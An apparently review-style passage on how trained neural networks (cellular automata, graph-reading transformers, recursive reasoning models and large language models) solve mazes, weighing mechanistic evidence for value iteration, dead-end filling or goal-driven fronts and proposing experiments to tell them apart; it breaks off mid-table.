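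Earle and colleagues also trained automata from scratch. One with about 22,000 weights reached an accuracy of 96.6 per cent on new 16-by-16 mazes and 88.8 per cent on 32-by-32 mazes. They report the share of mazes completed separately, as 96.9 per cent for the smaller size. In the example they plot, a trained automaton first lights up every open cell, then strengthens the cells between source and target while the rest fade. They describe no front spreading from either endpoint, and the fading resembles dead-end filling more than the hand-written flood.

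The early glow may have a simpler cause. *Neural Cellular Maze Solver*, an interactive article about another trained automaton, reports the same faint output across all open cells at the start. It attributes this to training that penalised errors at every step, which made an intermediate output the safest until the automaton had found the path. A front could still be moving through the 14 hidden channels, which the article doesn't plot.

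This automaton was trained on mazes that could contain loops. After about 100 steps, it solved more than 99 per cent of 1,000 test mazes. In one demonstration that began from a blank state, it chose a route of 21 squares over one of 25. Dead-end filling would have kept both routes, so the automaton must have learned a rule that is sensitive to length.

The automaton doesn't behave like value iteration either. The experimenters let it settle on a maze with a 17-square left route and a 21-square right route, then lengthened the left route to 25 squares. It kept to the left route, though it had chosen the right one when started from a blank state on the lengthened maze. Value iteration with a discount would have lowered the old values along the left route until the right one looked better.

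## Do transformers that read a maze as text work backward from the goal?

At least one small transformer works backward from the goal. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, examined a network that finds paths in trees. They found that it starts at the goal and steps back toward the root, one level per layer, a method called *backward chaining*. But the network passes along the names of nodes, not their values. Transformers trained on other kinds of graph seem to find paths without starting from the goal.

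### A maze written as a list

A transformer that reads a maze as text receives a list of connections between cells, followed by the start and the goal, and continues the text by writing the path. For the ring of eight cells, the list would contain S–a1, a1–a2, a2–G and five more connections. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) gives every cell its own *token* (a unit of text), separates the connections with semicolons, and uses special markers to introduce the start, the goal and the path. The connections come in random order, so two that touch in the maze may be far apart in the list.

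*Attention* lets the network join the connections in the list. In each layer, every position in the text computes a query, compares it with the keys at other positions, and copies information from those whose keys match best. A position that holds G can therefore find the connection a2–G anywhere in the list. It can't look up what leads to a2 until an earlier layer has found a2, so each lookup in a chain needs its own layer.

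Many text transformers also have a *causal mask*, which lets each position use only itself and the text before it. If the connections come before the goal, everything the network computes at the connections is the same whichever goal follows, so it can't compute a goal-dependent value at each cell in the list, as a value iteration network does on its map. Any signal from the goal can build up only at the few positions after it.

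### One level per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues used 16-node trees in which each node had at most two children. The goal was always a *leaf*, a node without children. The network read the tree's connections, each written as parent then child, followed by the goal and the root. It then wrote the path from the root to the goal. It had six layers, with one attention head each, and 1.2 million weights.

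After training on 150,000 trees, the transformer wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible labelled trees, according to the formula Brinkmann and colleagues give.

The network has to identify which of the root's children leads to the goal before it outputs anything. Suppose the root S has two children, a1 and b1. The branch through a1 continues to a2 and then the goal G, and the branch through b1 continues to b2.

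- Layer 1 copies each parent to its child's position in the list, so the position of G now holds the pair (a2, G). It also copies the goal, G, to the last position in the text, where the network will write its next node.
- Layer 2 finds the pair whose child is G and copies a2 to the last position.
- Layer 3 finds the pair whose child is a2 and copies a1.
- Layer 4 finds the pair whose child is a1 and copies S.

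The last position now holds the chain G, a2, a1, S, and the network outputs a1. The chain omits the branch through b1 because no lookup leads there. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that make these lookups *deduction heads*. The first layer is used to gather pairs, so the other five can climb at most five levels.

Probes support the first step. A probe at the child's position recovered the pair with an F1 score of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). The score for recovering the goal at the path positions rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

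The stronger evidence comes from an intervention called *causal scrubbing*. If the head in layer 3 only writes the node two levels above the goal, its output should be the same for any two trees with the same node in that position. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that should give the same output, then measured how much of its performance the network kept.

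share recovered = (loss after the swap − loss of guessing) / (loss of the trained network − loss of guessing)

For goals up to five levels down, the share of loss recovered was close to 100 per cent. This measure barely registers small increases in loss. Guessing evenly among the network's 35 tokens gives a loss of 3.56, so if the trained network's loss were 0.01 and the swap raised it to 0.05, the share recovered would still be 99 per cent. But if the heads carried other essential information about the tree, swapping it out should have raised the loss far more than that.

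### When the goal is too deep

For longer paths, the same swaps did little harm in the first four layers, but swaps in the last two made the network confidently wrong, so those two layers must also do something else.

The network works backward from several nodes at once, including the goal. It uses spare positions in the text, such as commas, as *register tokens* that hold partial paths. Suppose the network has worked backward from the goal, G, to find the path B → C → G, while a register token holds the path A → E → B. Both paths contain B, so the network can join them into a path from A to G.

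A probe read the expected partial paths from the registers with an F1 score of 0.93. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote the registers with contents from another tree, the effect was zero for goals up to four levels down, very small at five, and large beyond that.

The network carries out these extra climbs before it has read the goal, so their starting points don't depend on the goal. Each register tends to start from a particular node. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. On a long path, the climb that begins at the goal covers only the last stretch, and the registers help if they happen to hold the missing stretch.

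When they don't, the network guesses by favouring children of the current node that have children of their own. In the last two layers, each connection raises its parent's score and lowers its child's, except that the heads skip connections leaving the current node. Leaves therefore lose score, while the two effects roughly cancel for most other nodes. The current node's children aren't lowered, so those with children of their own end up with higher scores. This resembles dead-end filling limited to one step ahead. It works well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few branches.

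### Names instead of values

The climb up the tree propagates information from the goal, but only to the goal's ancestors. Each node in a tree has one parent, so every lookup has one answer and there are no alternatives to compare. The network has no equivalent of the maximum over moves in a Bellman backup.

On the ring, the traveller can enter G from a2 or b4. A head that retrieves what leads to G would retrieve both, and later layers would have to follow two chains and compare their lengths. The experiment doesn't show whether a transformer would learn to do this. The detailed analysis also covers only lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, though Brinkmann and colleagues saw signs of similar mechanisms with other orders. They leave open whether large language models work this way.

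### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Later in 2024, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al.) described a faster method. The graphs had one-way connections and no cycles, but several connections could lead into the same node. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name only the next node on a path between them. Any path counted, so the network still didn't need to compare path lengths.

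The training graphs determined whether the network learned to search. In random graphs, looking one or two steps ahead was usually enough to find the right move, and a network trained on them did poorly on problems that required looking five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set in which every search depth was equally common. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 nodes each, was nearly perfect on all the test sets.

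In this network, each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, a position copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. If every set reaches four steps, the merged set can reach eight.

The table compares this with a climb from the goal on a nine-node chain that runs from the start, c0, to the goal, c8. In both cases, the network has already gathered the connections between nodes.

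| Further layers | Newest node in the climb from c8 | Farthest node in c0's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | c8 | c1 |
| 1 | c7 | c2 |
| 2 | c6 | c4 |
| 3 | c5 | c8 |
| 8 | c0 | c8 |

Climbing the chain takes eight layers, and merging takes three. This fits earlier theoretical work, cited by Saparov and colleagues, in which the number of layers a transformer needs to tell whether two nodes are connected grows with the logarithm of the graph's size.

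Each node could instead store the nodes from which a traveller can reach it. Saparov and colleagues leave the direction open. In both versions, all nodes expand their sets at once, and the goal has no special role. If each set lists the nodes ahead, the goal is in c7's set from the beginning, enters c6's after one merge, c5's and c4's after two, and the rest after three. A researcher who recorded only when the goal entered each set would see it reach nearer nodes first, which could look like a front spreading from the goal.

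To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and kept those that affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each one depended on. An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges linked every node on the path to the final answer. Merging explained almost all examples in the trained networks but not in an untrained one, so the method doesn't find merges in every network. The method doesn't rule out other procedures running alongside merging.

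The sets also grew more slowly than they could have. The network had more layers than it needed, so training didn't push it to double its reach at every layer. This may be why a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also do searches of 13 and 14 steps but failed on longer ones.

The share of training runs in which an eight-layer transformer learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and on graphs of 31 nodes, larger networks didn't learn it more reliably. Saparov and colleagues suggested that looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, might do better. The recursive models since tested on hard mazes are of this general kind.

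### Shortest paths from a map of connections

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) found a third method in transformers trained to write shortest paths on graphs that do require comparing routes. The graphs in their paper, *Spectral Journey*, had up to ten nodes, with two-way connections and loops. Two layers were enough for 99.42 per cent accuracy on new graphs. That is too few layers to work backward from the goal one step per layer when the path can have nine steps, and Cohen and colleagues found no sign of such a procedure.

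The first layer instead seems to give each connection a position in an abstract space, where connections that are close in the graph are close together. A standard method in spectral graph theory computes such positions from the *line graph*, which has a point for each connection and a link between two points if their connections share a node. The line graph's normalised Laplacian is a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each pair of linked points, where dᵢ is the number of links at point i. Its eigenvectors give the coordinates, starting with the eigenvector with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

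Take a chain of five nodes, b1–S–a1–a2–G, with the traveller at S. The first coordinate of each connection is as follows.

| Connection | b1–S | S–a1 | a1–a2 | a2–G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.58 |

The path-finder compares the connections at the current node with those at the goal and follows the one nearest to a goal connection. At S, b1–S has a gap of 1.16 to a2–G and S–a1 has a gap of 0.99, so it moves to a1. There, a1–a2 has a gap of only 0.17, so it moves to a2 and then to G.

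This also works in mazes with loops. On the ring of eight cells, the first two coordinates place the eight connections evenly around a circle. Of the pairs with one connection at S and the other at G, the closest is S–a1 and a2–G, which are a quarter turn apart, so the traveller goes the short way.

Nothing spreads from the goal here. The coordinates are the same for every goal, and the causal mask guarantees this in the network because the list comes before the goal. The goal matters only in the second layer, where some heads attend to the goal's connections and others to the current node's. In the four-head network, the head for the current node gave that node's connections an average normalised attention of 0.75, compared with 0.03 for other connections.

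Distances between connections in the network's first-layer activations correlated at 0.92 with the spectral distances. But Cohen and colleagues did not change these activations to see whether the path changed, so the evidence that the network uses them is indirect. They also predicted that a network would need more numbers per position than a graph has connections, which is at most 45 here. A network with 64 numbers per position learned the task. One with 32 did not, but it did learn when graphs had at most 25 connections. These results fit the theory, although larger networks often learn more for other reasons.

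They also wrote the method as a program, which found 99.32 per cent of the shortest paths. This is close to the network's accuracy, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the program had help that the network didn't. One coordinate was enough for about 80 per cent of graphs, and for the others they used as many as the program needed to succeed. They also don't report whether the program and the network fail on the same graphs. Shared failures were the most convincing part of the case that DT-Net fills dead ends.

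The network's mistakes are consistent with an approximate method. They tended to occur when other routes were only slightly longer than the shortest one. Exact value iteration would still distinguish such routes, but a method that relies on distances in an abstract space could easily confuse them.

### Transformers that contain a map

Two studies looked for an internal map in transformers trained on actual mazes. In the earlier one, Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the path. By the second layer of their best network, the probes could reconstruct most of a maze's walls from that token alone. In a smaller network, one attention head mostly attended to cells one step from the current cell.

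The best network, with about 9.6 million weights, wrote exactly the right path for 82.4 per cent of new 6-by-6 loop-free mazes and reached the target in 99.2 per cent. Only 84.0 per cent of its paths avoided crossing walls, so in about 15 per cent of mazes it reached the target by going through a wall. This would be surprising if the network had worked back from the goal through the listed connections, because every step would then follow a real connection. The network was also less accurate at the first choice of direction than later in the path.

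The 2023 study was correlational, so it could not show that the networks used the maps that probes read from them. Some of its networks also solved mazes well even though probes could not read a map from them. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) followed up with interventions on two networks of about 19 million weights, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of loop-free mazes.

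In both networks, heads in the first layer gather the two ends of each connection at the semicolon that follows it, much as the tree network gathers parents and children. Spies and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large set. They found that nearly every connection had its own feature in one maze network, while in the other each connection had its own feature plus one shared by all connections.

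The researchers then switched these features on and off. In one example, they turned on the feature for a connection that the maze didn't have, and the network wrote a path that used it. Across 200 mazes per connection, adding connections worked more often than removing them. In one network, adding worked 35 per cent of the time and removing never worked. To test removal, the researchers had to start with an extra connection in the text, and that network couldn't handle lists of connections longer than those in its training.

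The networks therefore use their map, but neither study identified a search algorithm. An added connection could change the path whether the search began at the start, the goal or both, so this doesn't show how they search. The map can't depend on the goal, because the network builds it at the semicolons, before it reads the start and goal.

### Writing the search out

A transformer can also search by writing down its steps, so the search isn't limited by its number of layers. Saparov and colleagues cite Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a transformer that writes intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Such a transformer can therefore, in principle, carry out depth-first search, following one route until it gets stuck and then backing up. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

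Saparov and colleagues gave networks a graph and the nodes visited so far, and trained them to write the next node in a depth-first search. Each step needs only a few lookups to find an unvisited neighbour of the current node, or to back up if there is none. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried. Learning still became harder as graphs grew, and larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Plain depth-first search uses the goal only to decide when to stop, so a network that learned it perfectly would spread nothing from the goal.

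*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) describes a similar experiment with large commercial models, in which 19 model configurations were given pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path as a list of moves. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort solved 96 of the 100 main mazes. With reasoning switched off, it solved only 15, and eight of those had no walls or almost none.

In their written reasoning, Anthropic's Claude models first turned the picture into rows of text, then tried routes from the start, backed out when they hit a wall, and compared the lengths of the routes that worked. The paper calls this breadth-first search in prose, but following one route at a time is closer to depth-first search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a grid even when instructed to trace the path visually instead.

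Much of the difficulty was in reading the picture. When given a correct text grid instead, Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 mazes, up from 6, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90, up from 31.

GPT-5.5's reasoning is hidden, so its method has to be inferred. Rodríguez Salgado points out that the model solved more mazes with more reasoning effort and did badly on long paths. This is evidence that it searches step by step, but it doesn't show the direction, because a written search backward from the goal would produce the same pattern.

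GPT-5.5 solved four of ten 20-by-20 mazes, and three of those four had no path. It ran out of output space on two others. On three more, it gave the right path length but a path that the scoring rejected. The benchmark accepts at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so some of the rejected paths may have been valid if their mazes had more than 50.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two text formats for the same mazes, which could contain loops. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80 to 86 per cent of small mazes given as lists of connections, but only 16 to 34 per cent given as grids of characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 78 per cent of the smallest mazes in list form with that instruction, but almost none without it. Not all models struggle with grids, since Opus 4.7 solved 90 of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes from a text grid.

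Li and colleagues also asked the models several questions about distances in the same maze, with the last question identical to the first. The models generally worked out the repeated answer from scratch, though they could have looked it up if they had stored a table of distances. But these tests only cover what the models write. Neither paper examined the activations behind each written step, where the models could still be working backward a short way from the goal.

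## Do recursive reasoning models spread a signal from the goal?

Recursive reasoning models apply a small transformer to their own hidden state many times before they answer. This gives them enough steps to spread a signal outward from the goal, as a value iteration network does. But three studies from 2026 suggest that the best-known of these models solves most mazes in its first few rounds, and none of the studies shows a signal starting at the goal.

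### Two models and a benchmark

The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has about 27 million weights. It reads a maze as a grid and keeps two lists of numbers for every cell, a low-level state L and a high-level state H. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) gives the updates roughly as follows.

L ← f(L, H + x)

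H ← g(H, L)

Here, x is the encoded maze, and f and g are transformers with four layers each. In each *segment*, the model goes through two cycles of updating L twice and then H once. After each segment, an output layer uses H to label every cell, including whether it is on the path. The model can run up to 16 segments and carries its states from one to the next.

A segment therefore takes six passes through a four-layer transformer, or 24 layers, and sixteen segments take 384 layers. There is no causal mask, so every cell can use information from every other cell in each layer.

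Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Tiny Recursive Model* (TRM), also from 2025, uses a single transformer for both low-level and high-level updates. On mazes, it makes four low-level updates before each high-level one and repeats this three times, so each step takes 15 passes through the transformer.

The usual maze benchmark for these models is Maze-Hard, which has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes, each 30 by 30 cells. The network has to mark a shortest path from start to goal, and its answer counts only if it matches the stored path exactly. *The Lagrangian Brain* lists published scores of 74.5 per cent for HRM and 85.3 per cent for TRM.

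These scores understate how often the models find a route. When Rodrigues and Kang ran the released HRM on 1,000 test mazes, it drew a valid path in 92.4 per cent. Some of these valid paths must have been longer than the stored path, or equally short but different from it.

### What a front would predict

A front from the goal would settle nearby cells before distant ones, and longer routes would need more iterations.

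The number of segments this takes depends on how far the front moves in each layer. Figures in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) suggest that Maze-Hard routes are about 115 cells long. Miyanishi and Morimura treat a cell and its two neighbours on the path as local, and put the share of path cells that are local by chance at 0.026, or about 3 in 115.

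| HRM's front advances one cell per | Cells covered in a segment | Segments needed for 115 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | 1 | 115 |
| Transformer pass | 6 | about 19 |
| Layer | 24 | about 5 |

HRM stops after 16 segments, so only the fastest of these fronts could cover a typical route. Even then, HRM would need extra time to trace the path back from the start.

### Most mazes take only two segments

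Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied HRM mainly on Sudoku. On hard puzzles, its error often stayed high for many segments and then suddenly dropped to zero. If a signal spread slowly from the goal, mazes would show a similar delay, because the right path couldn't appear until the signal reached the start. But on Maze-Hard, successful runs nearly always found the solution in very early segments.

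Rodrigues and Kang tested HRM on 300 mazes. It drew a valid path in 24.7 per cent of them at step 0 and 88.7 per cent at step 1, then levelled off near 93 per cent. Step 0 must be the output after the first segment, because the model's starting state contains no information about the maze. Two segments, or 48 layers, are therefore enough for most mazes. After 48 layers, a front that moved one cell per layer would have covered less than half of a typical route.

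Miyanishi and Morimura found that the hidden states of both HRM and TRM changed most sharply at the first step on mazes. The output after that step already contained much of the final path. If a signal spread slowly from the goal, the changes would be spread over many steps. But this is weaker evidence, because a network that starts every maze from the same state has to change a lot at first, whatever its method.

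HRM's training may explain why it finishes early. The training program scores the output after every segment and doesn't backpropagate errors into earlier segments. This rewards each segment, including the first, for producing the whole path at once.

These results make it very unlikely that a front spreads from the goal over many segments. They don't rule out a signal that spreads quickly within one segment, because attention isn't limited to neighbouring cells. For example, if each merge doubled the reach, the set-merging method that Saparov and colleagues found in text transformers could cover 128 steps in seven merges, which would fit easily within 24 layers. However, that method doesn't start from the goal.

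None of the three studies groups its maze results by route length or reports the order in which cells settle. To test for a fast front, researchers would have to look between the layers of the first two segments.

### Which cells influence which

Miyanishi and Morimura also added random noise to the hidden state at one cell and measured how much the states at other path cells changed. Their locality score is the share of the total change that falls on the noisy cell and the cells one step away. Over 50 mazes, the score for noise in the high-level state was 0.373 for HRM and 0.580 for TRM, far above the chance level of 0.026. Much of the effect therefore stays near the noisy cell, even though attention could carry it to any cell.

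The score includes the noisy cell itself, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a signal passes from cell to cell. A cell that kept its own information and passed nothing on would also score highly. In a separate test using very small changes, about 70 per cent of the influence on a cell's high-level state in TRM came from that same cell, compared with 22.5 per cent in HRM.

TRM's low-level state, by contrast, had a locality score of 0.032, so noise in that state spread almost evenly along the path. A model that can spread information this widely does not have to pass it between neighbours.

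The locality score also combines influence in both directions along the path, so a high score can't show whether influence runs mainly one way. If a signal spreads outward from the goal, changing one cell should affect cells farther from the goal but not those nearer to it.

### Overwriting the hidden states

While HRM worked on a maze, Rodrigues and Kang either set one of its states to zero or replaced it with the state from a different maze. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of mazes for which HRM produced a valid path. With its states left alone, that share was 92 to 94 per cent.

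| Change | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Set to zero at the last step only | −38.5 | no worse than −4.5 |
| Replaced at step 4 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Replaced at the last step | −26 | −43 to −56 |

HRM still drew a valid path in about 61 per cent of mazes when its high-level state was set to zero at every step, and in about 85 per cent when its low-level state was set to zero instead. So in most mazes, neither state by itself holds an essential record that builds up from segment to segment. Either each state can make up for the loss of the other, or the model can redo most of the work within a segment.

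Replacing the low-level state did far more damage than erasing it. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that on mazes the low-level state carries the path while the model is working, and that the high-level state matters most for the final output.

The replacement test is also some evidence against value iteration. With enough rounds, discounted value iteration would correct values carried over from another maze. HRM had at least 11 segments (264 layers) left after the replacement at step 4, but it still failed on many mazes that it would otherwise have solved. DT-Net, the convolutional maze solver, recovered from a similar replacement in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. A front that marks each cell only once might also fail to recover, because marks left over from the other maze could block it.

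A more direct test would be to look for distances from the goal in the hidden states. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes to read these distances but marked the results as unreliable. Other probes detected whether a cell was within five steps of the goal with about 98 per cent accuracy. That figure may mean little, because a probe that always predicts "no" would also score 98 per cent if only 18 of the 900 cells were that close. Probes for closeness to the start did equally well, so these results give no evidence that the goal has a special role.

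They also edited the hidden states to remove the directions their probes had found. This changed HRM's answers about as little as removing random directions did, so even a successful distance probe would not have shown that the model uses distances.

Rodrigues and Kang tested whether HRM needs its two levels by comparing it with simpler networks, but only on Sudoku. A recurrent transformer with a single state solved 51.4 per cent of 500 puzzles, slightly more than HRM. A one-pass transformer with eight layers solved at most 0.4 per cent. Repetition clearly matters for Sudoku, but the two levels don't seem to. Repetition may matter less for mazes, since HRM solves most of them in two segments, but Rodrigues and Kang did not train a one-pass transformer on Maze-Hard.

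### A front written by hand

In *The Lagrangian Brain*, Yuhang He and Si Wu solve Maze-Hard with a front of activity that spreads from the goal. Each open cell has a number called a *multiplier*, which starts at zero. The goal becomes active first. At each step, an inactive cell becomes active if a neighbour is active and its own multiplier is below 0.5. Becoming active adds 4 to the cell's multiplier, which then shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so the cell can't become active again for about 208 steps. The front reaches each cell after a number of steps equal to the cell's distance from the goal.

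The multipliers show how long ago the front passed. On the ring of eight cells, the front reaches b1 at step 4. At that step, the multipliers on one side of the ring are as follows.

| | G | a2 | a1 | S | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at which the front arrived | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Multiplier at step 4 | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.92 | 3.96 | 4.00 |

The traveller always moves to the neighbour with the smallest multiplier, so it goes from S to a1. In large mazes the oldest multipliers could become too small to store, so the program keeps their logarithms instead.

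He and Wu acknowledge that this is breadth-first search, and they built it in. Training determined only the order of directions for breaking ties and which end the front starts from, out of 48 possible combinations. A front from the start would also find a shortest path, which the program could then reverse, so starting at the goal only helps to match the stored answers.

The method matched the stored path in all 1,000 test mazes. It was also correct on all 300 larger loop-free mazes, which had up to 64 times the area of the training mazes. Breadth-first search works at any size, so these mazes were a weaker test than their size suggests. They also had no ties to break, so the preference learned in training made no difference. The preprint is dated November 2026, and the researchers' figures have not been independently replicated.

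He and Wu also argue that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can tell whether two cells are connected in mazes of every size. Their argument assumes that two classes of computation are different, as theorists generally believe. HRM has at most 384 layers, so this limit would apply to it too, but it doesn't imply that HRM fails on 30-by-30 mazes.

The perfect score shows that a simple tie-breaking rule reproduces every stored path in the Maze-Hard test set. A model that finds a shortest path but breaks ties differently will therefore lose points, which may account for part of the gap between the hand-written front and the trained models.

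It may also help explain why Ren and Liu could raise HRM's score from 74.5 to 92.1 per cent by taking a majority vote among ten versions saved at different points in training. The versions must have missed different mazes, and some of those misses may have been ties. Ren and Liu also tried adding a copy of each maze with the start and goal swapped, which leaves the path unchanged. This raised the score only to 76.7 per cent, but a vote between two answers can't settle a disagreement, so the result is weak evidence about whether HRM treats the two ends differently.

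He and Wu ran a control experiment with no signal from the goal. They recorded every 3-by-3 pattern of walls and path cells in the training solutions and prohibited all others. These local rules require that a path never enter a wall and that each of its cells have two neighbours on the path, except for the two ends, which have one. A program then adjusted the cells to satisfy the rules, making up to two million updates per maze. It didn't find a valid path in any test maze, and He and Wu conclude that the goal's signal supplies the direction that the local rules lack.

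However, the control removes more than the goal's signal, because it replaces the whole search with local rules. A front spreading from the start would have solved these mazes. So would depth-first search, which uses the goal only to determine when to stop, though its paths might not have been the shortest. The control shows that local rules about what a path looks like were not enough for this program to find one, but it doesn't show that the missing information has to come from the goal.

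## How can one tell that a network spreads value from the goal?

A network that outputs the correct path through a loop-free maze could have found it by any of several procedures, including value iteration, dead-end filling, a flood from the goal or a search from the start. A *plain flood* marks each cell once with its number of steps from the goal and never revises the mark. A search from the start marks each cell with its number of steps from the start, then traces the path back from the goal. To tell these procedures apart, a researcher has to change the maze in a way that affects them differently, or record the order in which the network's activations change.

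The table gives six tests, with the nearest experiment on a trained network in the last column. The predictions come from reasoning about how each procedure works, not from experiments.

| Test | Value iteration | Plain flood from the goal | Dead-end filling | Search from the start | Nearest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record when a signal first reaches each cell | Later for cells farther from the goal | Later for cells farther from the goal | Depends on the depth of side branches | Later for cells farther from the start | None known |
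| Move only the start | Values stay the same | Step counts stay the same | Changes only where the old and new paths differ | Step counts change almost everywhere | None known |
| Move only the goal | Values change almost everywhere | Step counts change almost everywhere | Changes only where the old and new paths differ | Step counts stay the same | Edits to a goal signal, judged by behaviour |
| Close a corridor midway through the computation | Values correct themselves | Old step counts remain | The new dead end fills up | Old step counts remain | A route lengthened after the network had settled |
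| Make some steps cost more | Cheapest route | Fewest steps | Keeps every loop | Fewest steps | None known |
| Stop after n iterations | Good moves out to about n steps from the goal | Good moves out to about n steps from the goal | Short side branches gone, long ones left | No path unless the goal is within n steps | Success at different depths, in separately trained networks |

Value iteration and the flood differ only when a corridor closes or costs vary. Adding a loop to the maze, the test that exposed DT-Net, distinguishes dead-end filling from the other three methods. It can't distinguish those three from each other because they all choose the shorter route.

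### When the signal arrives

If every cell starts at zero, value arrives at a cell when the cell first becomes nonzero. The hand-written front in *The Lagrangian Brain* reaches a cell at distance d after d updates. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a maze solver with a hidden layer whose values fall by a fixed amount with each step away from the goal. In that layer, a cell at distance d first becomes nonzero after d + 1 updates. Because the two systems differ by one update, a tester should measure how much later farther cells change rather than the absolute number of updates.

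In the second system, the signal lets the solver handle mazes with loops. Without the hidden layer, the solver fills dead ends on loop-free mazes, and it solved none of the Maze-Hard test mazes, which contain loops. With the layer, it solved 99.9 per cent of them. But its designers added the layer to deal with loops, so this isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

A tester could run the same maze twice with the goal in different places, and record the first iteration at which each cell's activations differ. Recording when each cell's activations first become nonzero would not work in most trained networks, because every cell has nonzero activations from the first layer. The most useful cells to check are close to the goal in a straight line but far from it along the corridors, because a signal that leaks through walls will reach them too early.

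Even a clean result would show only that information about the goal spreads. Dead-end filling could produce a similar result. If the goal moves out of a dead end, the rule starts deleting that corridor one cell at a time from its closed end, so the differences spread away from the old goal. These differences stop where the old and new paths join, whereas a change in values would reach every connected cell.

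*TACIT* (2026) describes a model that turns a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution. The paper reports that the path seems to appear along its whole length at once, rather than as an advancing front, and attributes this to attention. But the pictures it describes come from different stages of training, so they show how the model improved, not the order of events within one run. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer also shows that a model with attention can use a step-by-step method.

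### Moving one end at a time

Moving the start and then the goal is probably the most practical test, because it works on the mazes a network was trained on. If the network runs value iteration, moving the goal should change its activity at almost every cell, and moving the start should change nothing. If it searches from the start, the reverse should hold. If it fills in dead ends, both moves should have the same limited effect.

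The original value iteration network passes half of this test by design. Moving the start cannot change its value map, because the network uses the traveller's position only after the map is finished. Other networks receive the start as part of the maze picture, so moving it will change nearby activations whatever method the network uses. A network that marks a path must also use the start at some point. The comparison should therefore cover cells far from the start, in the early iterations.

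### Closing a corridor midway

Suppose the passage between a1 and a2 on the ring of eight cells closes in both directions after backup 3, when S already has a value of 0.81. Only the long route remains. The later backups are as follows.

| After backup | a2 | a1 | S | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | 0.729 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.590 | 0.6561 | 0.729 |

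At backup 4, a1 no longer receives anything from a2, but it still gets 0.9 × 0.81 from S, whose value came from a1. For a while, each of these two cells is updated from the other's outdated value. By backup 6, all the values are correct and a traveller at S moves to b1. A plain flood would leave a1 marked as two steps from the goal, and the traveller would walk to the closed passage.

A network could fail this test and still propagate value. For example, MVProp never lowers a cell's value during one computation, so it handles changing maps only by restarting the computation after every move.

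Closing a corridor is also a poor test for dead-end filling, because dead-end filling handles the change well. The closure turns a1 and a2 into dead ends, and the next round deletes both. Opening a wall is a better test, because dead-end filling can't restore cells it has already deleted, while value iteration can raise their values.

### Unequal costs and early stopping

Penalising some steps more than others shows whether a network spreads values or only step counts. With a penalty of 0.3 for entering a1, value iteration sends the traveller at S the long way round, while a plain flood still sends it through a1. A search from the start can also pass this test if it adds up penalties as it goes, as Dijkstra's algorithm does, so one needs a separate test to tell whether the signal begins at the goal or at the start.

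Stopping the network early is most informative when it can give a move for any cell. After one backup on the ring, a1 has a neighbour worth 1, while all of S's neighbours are still worth 0. Good moves should therefore appear first around the goal and spread outward. If the network only marks one path from a given start, a flood from the goal and a search from the start both fail until they have covered the distance between the two, so stopping early can't distinguish them.

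Studies that report success at different depths mostly train a separate network for each depth. A shallow network may learn to guess in ways that a deep one stopped early would not, so these results cannot replace a test that stops the same network at different depths.

### Why ordinary mazes hide direction

In an ordinary maze, the traveller can reverse every move, so the distance from start to goal equals the distance from goal to start. The input also marks both the start and the goal. A network that traces the path from the start can therefore give the same answer as one that works back from the goal, in the same number of iterations.

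A one-way door removes the symmetry. Suppose the passage between a1 and a2 has a door that opens only from a2 to a1. A traveller at S can enter a1 but can't continue to a2, so it must take the long route. The table shows the iteration at which each procedure first reaches each cell.

| Procedure | a2 | a1 | S | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
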